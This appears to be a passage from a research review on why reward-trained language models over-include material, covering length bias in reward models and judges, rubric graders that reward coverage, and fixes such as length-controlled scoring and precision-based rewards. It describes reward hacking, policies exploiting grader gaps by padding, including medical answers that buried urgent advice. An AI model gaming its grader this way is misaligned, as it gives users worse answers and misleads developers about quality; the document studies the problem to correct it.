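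*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in the economics of employment. In one example, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. For a fixed wage, the contractor will happily do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how to divide it. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all the effort there, because an hour of work is equally demanding wherever it goes and only punctuality earns extra money. When a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner does best to offer no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

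A grader that counts wanted items measures coverage but not brevity. The economists' remedy, a fixed wage, doesn't carry over to training because a policy that received the same score for every response would learn nothing. Developers have to either measure brevity as well or accept some over-inclusion.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. In their theory, strong incentives are safer when workers own what careless work would damage, which for a freelancer might be a reputation. A policy in training has strong incentives like the freelancer's but no reputation to lose, so padding that annoys readers lowers its reward only if the grader notices.

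Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied this model to AI graders. They treat a policy's behaviour as a mixture, driven partly by the score and partly by the purpose behind it. If λ is the share that the score drives, u the weight a quality deserves and g the weight the grader gives it, the policy acts on

λg + (1 − λ)u

Suppose coverage and brevity both deserve a weight of 1, but the grader gives coverage 2 and brevity 0. With λ at 0.5, the policy acts on weights of 1.5 and 0.5, so it favours coverage three to one where the user would weigh them equally. Wang and Huang explain unnecessarily long responses this way. Their proof that some distortion is inevitable assumes that every grader misses some quality and that behaviour follows the grader, which is close to assuming the result. The size of the distortion depends on λ and the weights,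 which can be found only by experiment.

### Four hard cases

Suppose three graders in ten give a point for a disclaimer that no reader looks at, and the rest ignore it. A writer who can't tell which grader is scoring gains 0.3 points on average by including it. Including it is a hedge against uncertainty about the grader, but it is also exploitation, because the disclaimer can't help any reader. "Wanted" in the fifth premise therefore has to mean wanted by the reader. If it meant wanted by the grader, any text that some grader credits would satisfy the premise.

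Wang and colleagues looked for material of this kind by pairing responses to the same prompt that had nearly equal quality but very different training scores. Across 228 pairs, disclaimers, lists of outside resources and concluding summaries appeared mainly in the response with the inflated score. None of the responses contained text addressed to the grader. But when the researchers deleted concluding summaries and rescored the responses, quality usually fell by more than the training score did. So a summary that looks like padding may add more to quality than to the training score, and the type of text is a poor guide to whether it exploits the grader.

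A student who writes down everything they know is a harder case. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea of hiding exam criteria back to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted civil service candidates to be unable to predict the questions so that they would study the whole field. In the exam itself, a student might fill ten pages because the marker adds a point for each correct fact and never deducts one. The long script is honest evidence if the exam is meant to measure how much the student knows, but the student is exploiting the marking if it is meant to measure whether they can pick out what matters.

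The formal model that Ederer and colleagues built is close to the hedge, but in their model hedging depends on risk aversion. An agent divides effort between two tasks, privately finds one of them easier, and doesn't know which will earn the higher rate of pay. A sufficiently risk-averse agent works on both to insure itself. An agent that doesn't mind risk considers only the average rates and concentrates on the easier task. The inclusion rule didn't need risk aversion because including one item in a response didn't take effort away from another. When criteria are hidden, an agent with limited effort may therefore balance its work across tasks, while a model that can add text with little effort may write long responses.

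Suppose a lawyer's memo lists forty risks in the purchase of a company, most of which will come to nothing. If one risk has a 1% chance of costing the client a million dollars, and a warning would prevent the loss, the warning is worth $10,000 on average and takes a few minutes to read. The client is right to want it, even though they will probably never need it. A hedge should be judged on what the writer could have known at the time, even if most of it later proves unnecessary. But a lawyer who pastes in the same forty risks after the client has asked only about tax is acting from habit.

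In the fourth case, the response is optimal for the score but bad for the user, as with the usage example that gained 0.6 points and left its reader 0.2 worse off. Such a response is rational if the aim is the score, but that doesn't mean a developer should want it or the user should put up with it.

### Hedging that happens in training

Training on varied rubrics can produce a hedge even if the policy never represents a grader. If 30% of the rubrics give two points for a usage example and every grader deducts 0.2 for the added text, responses with an example score 0.4 points more on average, and training makes them more common. A writer who saw a 30% chance that the grader wanted an example and applied the inclusion rule would also include one.

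Economists often describe people or firms as acting "as if" they were maximising something, and judge the description by its predictions. Wang and Huang explicitly adopt this position, citing Milton Friedman, and require only that some objective could account for the agent's observed behaviour. This is a reasonable way to predict what training will produce, but it doesn't establish what a model will do when it learns something new. In that situation, a model that hedges by reasoning about the grader behaves differently from one that follows a trained habit.

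A hedge learned in training reflects the graders used in training. If only 5% of actual users want a usage example, the model may still supply one to everybody. Including the example was a best response to varied rubrics and has become a habit, so the same sentence can count as a hedge when we are explaining the training and as a habit when we are explaining the model's present behaviour.

Hedging of this sort is also likely to appear only where graders rewarded it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on prompts that left out what the question referred to. When the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, yet only 27 of 471 such answers (5.7%) first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. A model that hedged whenever it was in doubt would surely have done so more often, since it takes only a few words. The count relied on string matching and may have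 missed some unusual wordings, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

Whether training produces habits or reasoning about graders may depend on how varied the graders are. nostalgebraist suspects that many verbal tics come from language-model judges that developers apply uniformly and that a fixed phrase can satisfy. A model gains nothing by working out each time what such a judge rewards. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without it, and finds that more diverse training favours reasoning. If this holds for real models, the variation that makes the first premise true also makes a model more likely to be reasoning about its grader.

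### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations predict different responses to four changes. The table's middle column describes a writer who knowingly pursues a flawed score. If a model had learned to exploit the score without knowing it, the exploitation would behave like a habit.

| Change | Hedging over what the reader wants | Pursuing a flawed score | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
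| Reveal the criteria | Drops items now known to be unwanted, adds wanted ones it had left out | Keeps or adds whatever the grader wrongly credits | Little change |
| Announce a charge for extra text | Drops the items least likely to be wanted | Drops items that no longer earn more than the charge | Little change |
| Change beliefs about the grader | Changes only if the new belief bears on what the reader wants | Follows the new grader's tastes | No change |
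| Allow a question first | Asks if the answer is worth the cost, then includes only what is wanted | Asks if that would help the score | May ask, but writes as much afterwards |

Revealing the criteria is a weak test if extra text carries no penalty, because a hedger who learns that an item scores nothing gains no points by deleting it and might leave the length unchanged. Disclosure can also lengthen a response. In the ten-item example, the uncertain writer included fewer items than the informed one when the penalty was above 0.4. An experiment should therefore combine disclosure with a modest penalty and record which items and how many words disappear.

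Announcing a length penalty in the prompt is a more informative test than applying one during training. An effective penalty in training should shorten responses whether the cause is hedging, exploitation or habit, because it removes any behavior that no longer earns reward, including habits. Even a habit can depend on the prompt's wording, though. If training has punished a model for long answers to prompts containing "be brief", the model may shorten its response to that phrase without any belief about who is grading.

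An experimenter can separate habit from pursuit of the score by changing what a model believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) did this by implanting the belief that graders prefer double quotation marks. To separate either from a hedge on the reader's behalf, the experimenter has to change what the grader credits without changing what the reader wants. For instance, the prompt could state that the grader awards a point for a disclaimer and that software deletes the disclaimer before the user sees the response. A model trying to cover the user's possible needs would have no reason to include the disclaimer, while a model pursuing the score would add it every time.

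## Length and padding under human raters and reward models

The second premise of the hedge argument is that leaving out a wanted item lowers the grade more than including an unwanted one. Most of the evidence on this for graders that learn from human comparisons comes from studies of whether longer responses win.

### How a slight lean becomes a strong one

Each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt, the response a rater preferred and the response the rater rejected. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one over the other, and training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters choose the longer response 55.7% of the time and the reward model learns only that pattern, it will score the longer response about 0.23 points higher, because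 the formula converts that difference into a 55.7% probability of being preferred.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the lead. It usually maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. In theory, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. If a policy starts by writing a short and a long version equally often and β is 0.04, a lead of 0.23 points multiplies the odds of the long version by about 300. The best policy then writes the long version more than 99% of the time, although the raters were close to indifferent. Real training stops short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction.

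The values 55.7% and 0.04 come from experiments by Singhal, Xu and colleagues in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained small models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical question site (Stack), and conversations in which software generated a better and a worse reply (RLCD). They measured length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

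| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

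The fourth row compares responses of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer responses rather than better ones of the same length. The last row shows the results of replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on learned rewards.

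The policies may have learned more than padding. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, barely more than the original model, and still won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive ways of getting longer and so encouraged more descriptive writing. The judges were language models, which may have had their own length bias.

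The reward models preferred longer responses much more strongly than the raters did. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair and found that it learned little from most pairs. Where it was confident, it usually ranked the longer response higher, even when the rater had chosen the shorter one. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model that doesn't easily learn subtler qualities can come to depend on it.

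Responses can grow longer even if the training algorithm adds no length bias. *Cliff* (2026) analyses GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each response's score with its group's average. When training rewards correct answers, GRPO lengthens responses only if the correct ones in a group are longer on average than the incorrect ones. By the same algebra, when the scores come from a reward model, GRPO lengthens responses if the longer ones in a group tend to score higher.

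### Length-controlled evaluation

Developers met the same problem when they used language models to rank chatbots. AlpacaEval, a popular test, uses a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

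To correct for this, they fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from which chatbot wrote the answer, how hard the request was, and how much the two answers differed in length. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. The same three prompts now produced scores between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between the resulting chatbot ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had rewarded length more than voters did, although chance could explain the increase (p = 0.07).

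AlpacaEval's length correction can go too far. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had people compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with concise and detailed versions. People preferred the concise version 10.8% of the time, while AlpacaEval scored it 16.0% without the correction and 35.2% with it. They preferred the detailed version 61.6% of the time, while AlpacaEval scored it 65.8% without the correction and 54.1% with it. If people value some of what longer answers contain, correcting for length removes some of that value from the score. The corrected score can also still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's corrected score from 23% to 29% by changing the length it asked for.

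### Current graders

By 2026, some reward models were biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five reward models scored a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The correct answers averaged 171 words, or 477 after a language model had expanded them. An older reward model did far better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer ones did worse, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

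Model judges also differ. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the verbosity bias of 21 judges on a standard set of conversations and found that none exceeded 0.011, about a tenth of the effects studies reported in 2023. But it used only one scoring prompt and one definition of the bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired responses with expanded versions of them. Three judges favoured the expanded version, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12. When the researchers truncated the shorter response, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

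People and models still choose differently. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) exaggerated one feature of a response at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each pair of responses. Models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's. Length was one of the two features on which model judges differed most from people.

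### Added information or a sign of quality

Raters may prefer longer answers because they value the information in them, or because they take length as a sign of care and expertise. In the first case, extra words that add no information should not help.

Hu, Song and colleagues tested this by pasting the same answer three times and having GPT-4 compare the result with the single copy. The tripled answer lost more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, while answers that covered the relevant points more thoroughly won, so GPT-4 was evidently not judging by length alone.

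But a judge can reward information that nobody needs. When a user asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer with hundreds of words of reasoning, while people chose a much shorter one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, the judges did barely better than guessing.

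Lengthening an answer without adding information is difficult. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model lengthen each response and then rewrite the longer version back into a plain one, so that both versions would show the effects of rewriting. But in their published example, the longer version of a sentence on the benefits of exercise adds mentions of jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. The 60.1% preference for longer versions may therefore partly reflect the added information.

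The evidence that people treat length as a sign of quality is clearer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured confidence rather than choices between responses, but raters are probably more likely to choose answers they feel confident in. People can notice irrelevant material when they have a specific need. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants praised broad coverage when it was relevant, but one complained about a broad answer to a question only about meat dishes.

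So graders often penalise outright repetition, but many reward elaboration whether or not the reader needs it.

### The price of leaving things out

The second premise holds for many of these graders. Hu, Song and colleagues scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models, and all ten ranked the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. In nine of the ten, making an ordinary answer concise lowered its score more than making it detailed raised it. People showed the same asymmetry, with concise answers falling 39 points short of an even split and detailed ones exceeding it by only 12. About half of this shortfall disappeared when people compared concise answers with other short answers, so much of it came from being shorter than the alternative.

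However, a grader that rewards length itself supports the premise but undermines the hedge explanation. If the grader adds 0.1 points for any extra paragraph, the penalty c in the inclusion rule is −0.1, and pw exceeds it even when p is zero. A writer who knew what the grader wanted would still add the paragraph, so uncertainty isn't needed to explain the padding. The length-only experiments fit this bias better than a hedge, because their reward formula had no hidden criteria and the policy only had to approach a known length.

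Hedging explains over-inclusion better when graders credit relevant detail but give nothing for filler, as GPT-4 did when it rejected the tripled answers. The writer then has a reason to estimate which details will count. Newer reward models that penalise verbosity make c positive, which should lead even an uncertain writer to drop the items least likely to earn credit.

### Raters who want different things

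Most reward models are trained on choices from many raters, without data on who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. Merging different preferences into one score can favour an answer that nobody likes best.

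Suppose three equally common kinds of rater judge answers to the CSV request. One kind wants a usage example, another wants a test, and the third wants a note on speed. Three of the answers are short, each with a different one of these extras, and a fourth, inclusive answer has all of them. Each rater ranks the short answer with their preferred extra first, the inclusive answer second, and the other two short answers tied for last.

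When raters compare the inclusive answer with the short answer that has a usage example, only the third who want a usage example choose the short one. The split is the same for the other short answers, so the inclusive answer wins two-thirds of all its comparisons. The answer with a usage example wins a third of its comparisons with the inclusive answer and half of those with each other short answer, for an average of 44%.

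A reward model fitted to these choices scores the inclusive answer about 0.69 points above each short one, which means a two-thirds chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. Training the policy against this reward model makes it write the inclusive answer for everyone, although no rater ranked that answer first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited comparisons, a reward model of this type ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons a response would win. The count reflects the order in which raters rank responses but not how strongly they prefer one to another.

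Suppose each rater values their favourite short answer at 10 and the other two at 3, so any one short answer is worth 5.3 on average across raters. An inclusive answer worth 8 to everyone is better on average. If clutter cuts its value to 4, every rater still ranks it second, so the comparisons and the reward model's scores stay the same. But raters would now be better off, on average, with any one of the short answers.

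Pooling can also make responses too short. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to a minority and only slightly bothers the majority, but the majority wins most of the comparisons, so training removes it. When raters compare a response with and without one item, training keeps the item only if more than half of those with a preference want it. It might therefore remove the lawyer's warning about an unlikely million-dollar loss.

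In the CSV example, the inclusive answer covers different people's needs because their choices were combined into one score. After long training against that fixed score, the policy would have little uncertainty left to hedge against and could give the inclusive answer as a learned default. A user who says "I only want a test" gives both the policy and the reward model the missing information, but most users don't say this.

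How much over-inclusion comes from pooling is unknown. Siththaranjan and colleagues detected hidden context in real data, but they did not measure response length. When they combined comparisons in which raters judged helpfulness with others in which raters judged harmlessness, hidden context accounted for 47% of the variation in value in one of their models, compared with 11% and 23% for the separate sets.

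### Putting a price on length

If graders penalize length too little, developers can add a penalty of their own. Singhal and colleagues subtracted points for length during training. On two of their data sets, the policy then failed to improve its reward. On RLCD, the penalty cut responses from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred them to those from standard training only 44% of the time.

Changing the reward model's data sometimes worked better. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, this cut the policy's responses from 257 tokens to 148, and judges preferred the shorter responses 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a 0.62 correlation with length, and judges preferred the new responses only 44% of the time.

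Later methods try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues compared its internal activity on verbose and concise correct answers, found the direction in which they differed, and removed that component before the model computed a score. In the older reward model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five reward models' average accuracy on a general test fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the correction raised the share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which an artificially lengthened response is labeled the worse one, which reduced disagreement with people about length by only 3.4 points.

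A length penalty can also allow for how much text each prompt needs. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a company's internal use and compared each response's length with that of a stronger model's answer to the same prompt. They also strengthened the penalty for drift. On a public Russian test, responses shortened from 1,332 to 1,261 tokens and the score rose from 92.5 to 95.3. On the company's tasks, responses grew from 259 to 286 tokens and the score rose from 66.0 to 70.7. With a reward model also trained on the company's preference data, responses to those tasks were longer, at 362 tokens, and scored lower, at 68.6.

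A flat penalty per token can remove the wrong text. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with and without such a penalty, repeating each run four times. The strongest penalty cut responses from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both shifts. Lamparth and colleagues point out that expressions of doubt take up space and that reward models tend to score confidence highly. A length penalty therefore gives a policy an incentive to cut caveats first, including those the reader needs.

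## Rubric graders that pay for coverage

A rubric's criteria are written down, unlike a reward model's. One prompt in RubricHub, a large collection of prompts with rubrics written by language models, asks at what ages children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A parent who asks this mostly needs to hear "between one and four". *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reprints the prompt's rubric, which has 16 criteria. Fourteen reward specific content, including a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the injury, used at least twice each. The other two reward being brief and staying on the subject. Hardly anyone could guess most of these criteria from the question.

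### Why the score measures recall

In symbols, the usual rubric score is

score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the grader judges it met and 0 if not. A presence criterion asks the response to contain something. An absence criterion asks it to avoid something, such as false statements. When every criterion is a presence criterion, the score is the weighted share of wanted items that the response contains, which is recall.

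Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Added text can meet a presence criterion but will rarely undo one, so it loses points almost only by breaking absence criteria. Suppose a rubric has thirty equally weighted criteria, and another paragraph has a 20% chance of meeting one more presence criterion and a 5% chance of breaking an absence criterion. On average, the paragraph raises the score by 0.15/30, or half a percentage point. Once a response has broken an absence criterion, breaking it again loses no more points. In the inclusion rule, c is therefore close to zero, and a writer who can't see the rubric should include almost anything that might count.

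*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured these incentives before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) took an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, edited them, and recorded how the rubric score changed on a 100-point scale:

| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
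| Recommend an unwarranted, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

The large gain from material that no criterion required suggests that the grader matched text to criteria loosely. The needless test and the deletion changed the score no more than a paraphrase did. So adding text raised the score substantially, as the second premise of the hedge argument requires, but leaving out the most important advice barely lowered it. The paper's explanation is that a correct decision about urgency can earn the same number of points as a reminder to drink water, and the reminder is much easier to write.

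The study then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on this kind of reward. The model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700, and its score on a medical test's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate physician-written criteria for whether a response suits the person asking, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one emergency case, the advice to call 911 first appeared more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

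### What seeing the rubric is worth

Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in an untrained policy's prompt and asked it to write the best response it could. In medicine it earned 0.75 of the available points, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. In science it earned 0.65 with the rubric and 0.30 without. Two long training runs without the rubric in the prompt never raised the score above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science.

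These gaps are much larger than the ten-item example would suggest. In that example, knowing the criteria didn't raise the score when extra items carried no penalty, because the writer had already thought of all ten items and had room for them. The real policy could write at most 2,000 tokens, and the rubric also gave it facts it may not have known. Nearly half of the weight in the medical rubrics was on specific assertions, such as the claim that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The gaps therefore reflect uncertainty about both the grader and the facts.

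### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving if the grader credits criteria that the response doesn't meet. It can also meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. To separate these problems, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science prompts with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the responses against the same rubrics. On the untrained policy's responses, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of each.

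Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both graders mistakenly credited responses that met half of a two-part requirement, only implied a required claim, or stayed on topic without making the required point. Policies with two and four times as many parameters showed a similar rise under the weak grader.

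The strong grader did not solve the second problem. In its medical run, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4%. On 1-to-7 ratings made without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The trained policy did best in comparisons without the rubric in the science run with the strong grader, but it still won only 37.6% of them.

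The policy improved on presence criteria, where the rubrics put their weight. The share it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its largest gain was on criteria requiring a safety disclaimer, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria for specific assertions carried almost six times as much weight, but the share met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%, presumably because a policy can add a standard disclaimer without knowing much about the case.

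Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked each prompt through training. As responses met more presence criteria, they tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong showed almost no correlation (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They did not vary the balance of the rubrics to see whether the policy's behaviour changed, and they ran each training configuration only once.

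### The self-internalization gap

Marking every response with three expensive models is often impractical. A cheaper check is the comparison described earlier, of how probable the policy finds rubric-guided responses with and without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues call the difference the self-internalization gap and average it over ten responses to each of 300 prompts:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

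The gap is normally negative, and a value near zero means the policy writes much as it would if it had the rubric. For example, if the averages are −0.5 without the rubric and −0.3 with it, the gap is −0.2. A typical token is then about 82% (e^−0.2) as probable without the rubric as with it.

The gap correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four main runs. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing or began to widen partway through, even though the training score kept rising. A developer could use that turning point to decide when to stop training.

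Under the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, which suggests that the policy was learning what such rubrics usually ask for. Yet its medical responses nearly tripled in length over the same run. If responses were long because the policy was uncertain about the rubric, as the hedge explanation holds, they should have become shorter as it learned more. But when extra text carries almost no penalty, a policy that learns of more items that might count has reason to add them.

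### Charging for each sentence

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran the missing experiment by changing what the reward penalizes. Its reward, FORK, combines recall with precision.

A grader model first splits the response into sentences, leaving out headings and greetings. For each criterion the response meets, it identifies the sentences that contribute. The criterion has one point of credit, which those sentences share equally, so saying the same thing three times earns each sentence a third of a point. The grader then chooses a threshold for that response, and sentences whose total credit reaches it count as necessary. A separate check decides whether each sentence is factually correct. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is

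F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 1 this is the F1 score, and higher values give recall more weight.

Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria and a response has five sentences, all true. The first sentence alone meets one criterion and gets 1 point. The second alone meets another and shares a third criterion with the third sentence, so they get 1.5 and 0.5 points. The last two sentences get nothing, and the fourth criterion goes unmet. With a threshold of 0.6, two of the five sentences count as necessary, so precision is 0.4. Recall is 0.75, and F1 is 0.52. Deleting the last two sentences would raise F1 to 0.71.

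Suppose the writer could add a sixth sentence that might meet the fourth criterion. F1 would rise from 0.52 to 0.67 if it does and fall to 0.46 if it doesn't. The sentence is therefore worth adding only if its chance of success is above about 29%, which is close to the rule of thumb of half the current F1. Under the coverage reward, it would be worth adding with any chance of success above zero.

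Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 model on RubricHub's medical prompts with each of several rewards. GPT-5.4 measured the responses' recall and precision. It also compared each response with the untrained model's, without using the rubric. Lengths are in characters.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
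| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, more weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| F1, general criteria applied to each sentence | 33.8% | 47.7% | 4,312 | 44.0% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The improvement from 10.6% to 68.0% in the paper's abstract is measured against OnlineRubrics, a coverage method that adds new criteria during training. FORK's recall was about three points lower than with the standard coverage reward. Raising β to 1.25 closed that gap, and responses were still less than half as long as under the coverage reward. In science, where the coverage reward had lengthened responses less, FORK raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

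The two general criteria required every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped when the grader applied them to the response as a whole, but applying a similar pair to each sentence halved the response's length. This is likely because a single verdict doesn't penalize each additional unneeded sentence. Fewer than half of the untrained model's sentences were both necessary and correct, so almost every response probably failed the necessity criterion, and adding another paragraph to a failed response doesn't lower its score on that criterion any further. If all 16 responses to a prompt fail, the training algorithm gets no signal from that criterion, because it compares the responses with one another. The necessity criterion was also one of roughly thirty, so unless it had an unusually high weight, even passing it would have earned only a few points.

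*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had more success with a single general criterion, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This criterion raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2. It carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, and answers met it 46% of the time before training, so it could distinguish one response from another. Answers still became only 9% shorter.

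How much worse the coverage-trained responses are depends on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed judges to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, and Ryu and colleagues reused those instructions. When Ryu and colleagues tried different instructions, the win rate of one FORK variant, whose responses averaged 6,699 characters, rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. They did not include the coverage rewards in that check. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two judges without rubrics, and both preferred the untrained model in medicine. In science, one preferred it in 90% of the pairs it decided and the other in 1%. The evidence that coverage rewards produce long, repetitive medical answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that readers would prefer the untrained model's answers.

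### Changing how the points add up

Shorter answers are not always better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum response length during training, and answers became 42% shorter. Their score on the physicians' criteria was 27.1, only slightly higher than the longer answers' 26.0.

Changing how the points added up helped more. The researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. With the wording of the criteria unchanged, the physicians' score rose to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a single description, with a statement of what would make a response fail, raised it to 36.8. A reminder to drink water now earns no points if the response misses the rest of its group. But responses still ran to about 10,000 characters under both versions. All-or-nothing grading gives a writer a strong reason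 to cover everything within a group, and satisfying more groups still earns more points.

Rubric rewards don't always lengthen responses, either. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts that test whether it follows detailed instructions, each graded on about seven expert-written criteria. Average response length fell from 1,097 tokens to 733, and scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format. These prompts state many of the user's demands, so the model has less to guess, and demands about format can limit length. The medical rubrics, by contrast, put most of their weight on facts the user never mentioned.

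### Removing criteria at random

Yang and colleagues kept the criteria unchanged but made the reward less predictable. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 responses to the prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were comparable. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on separate tests.

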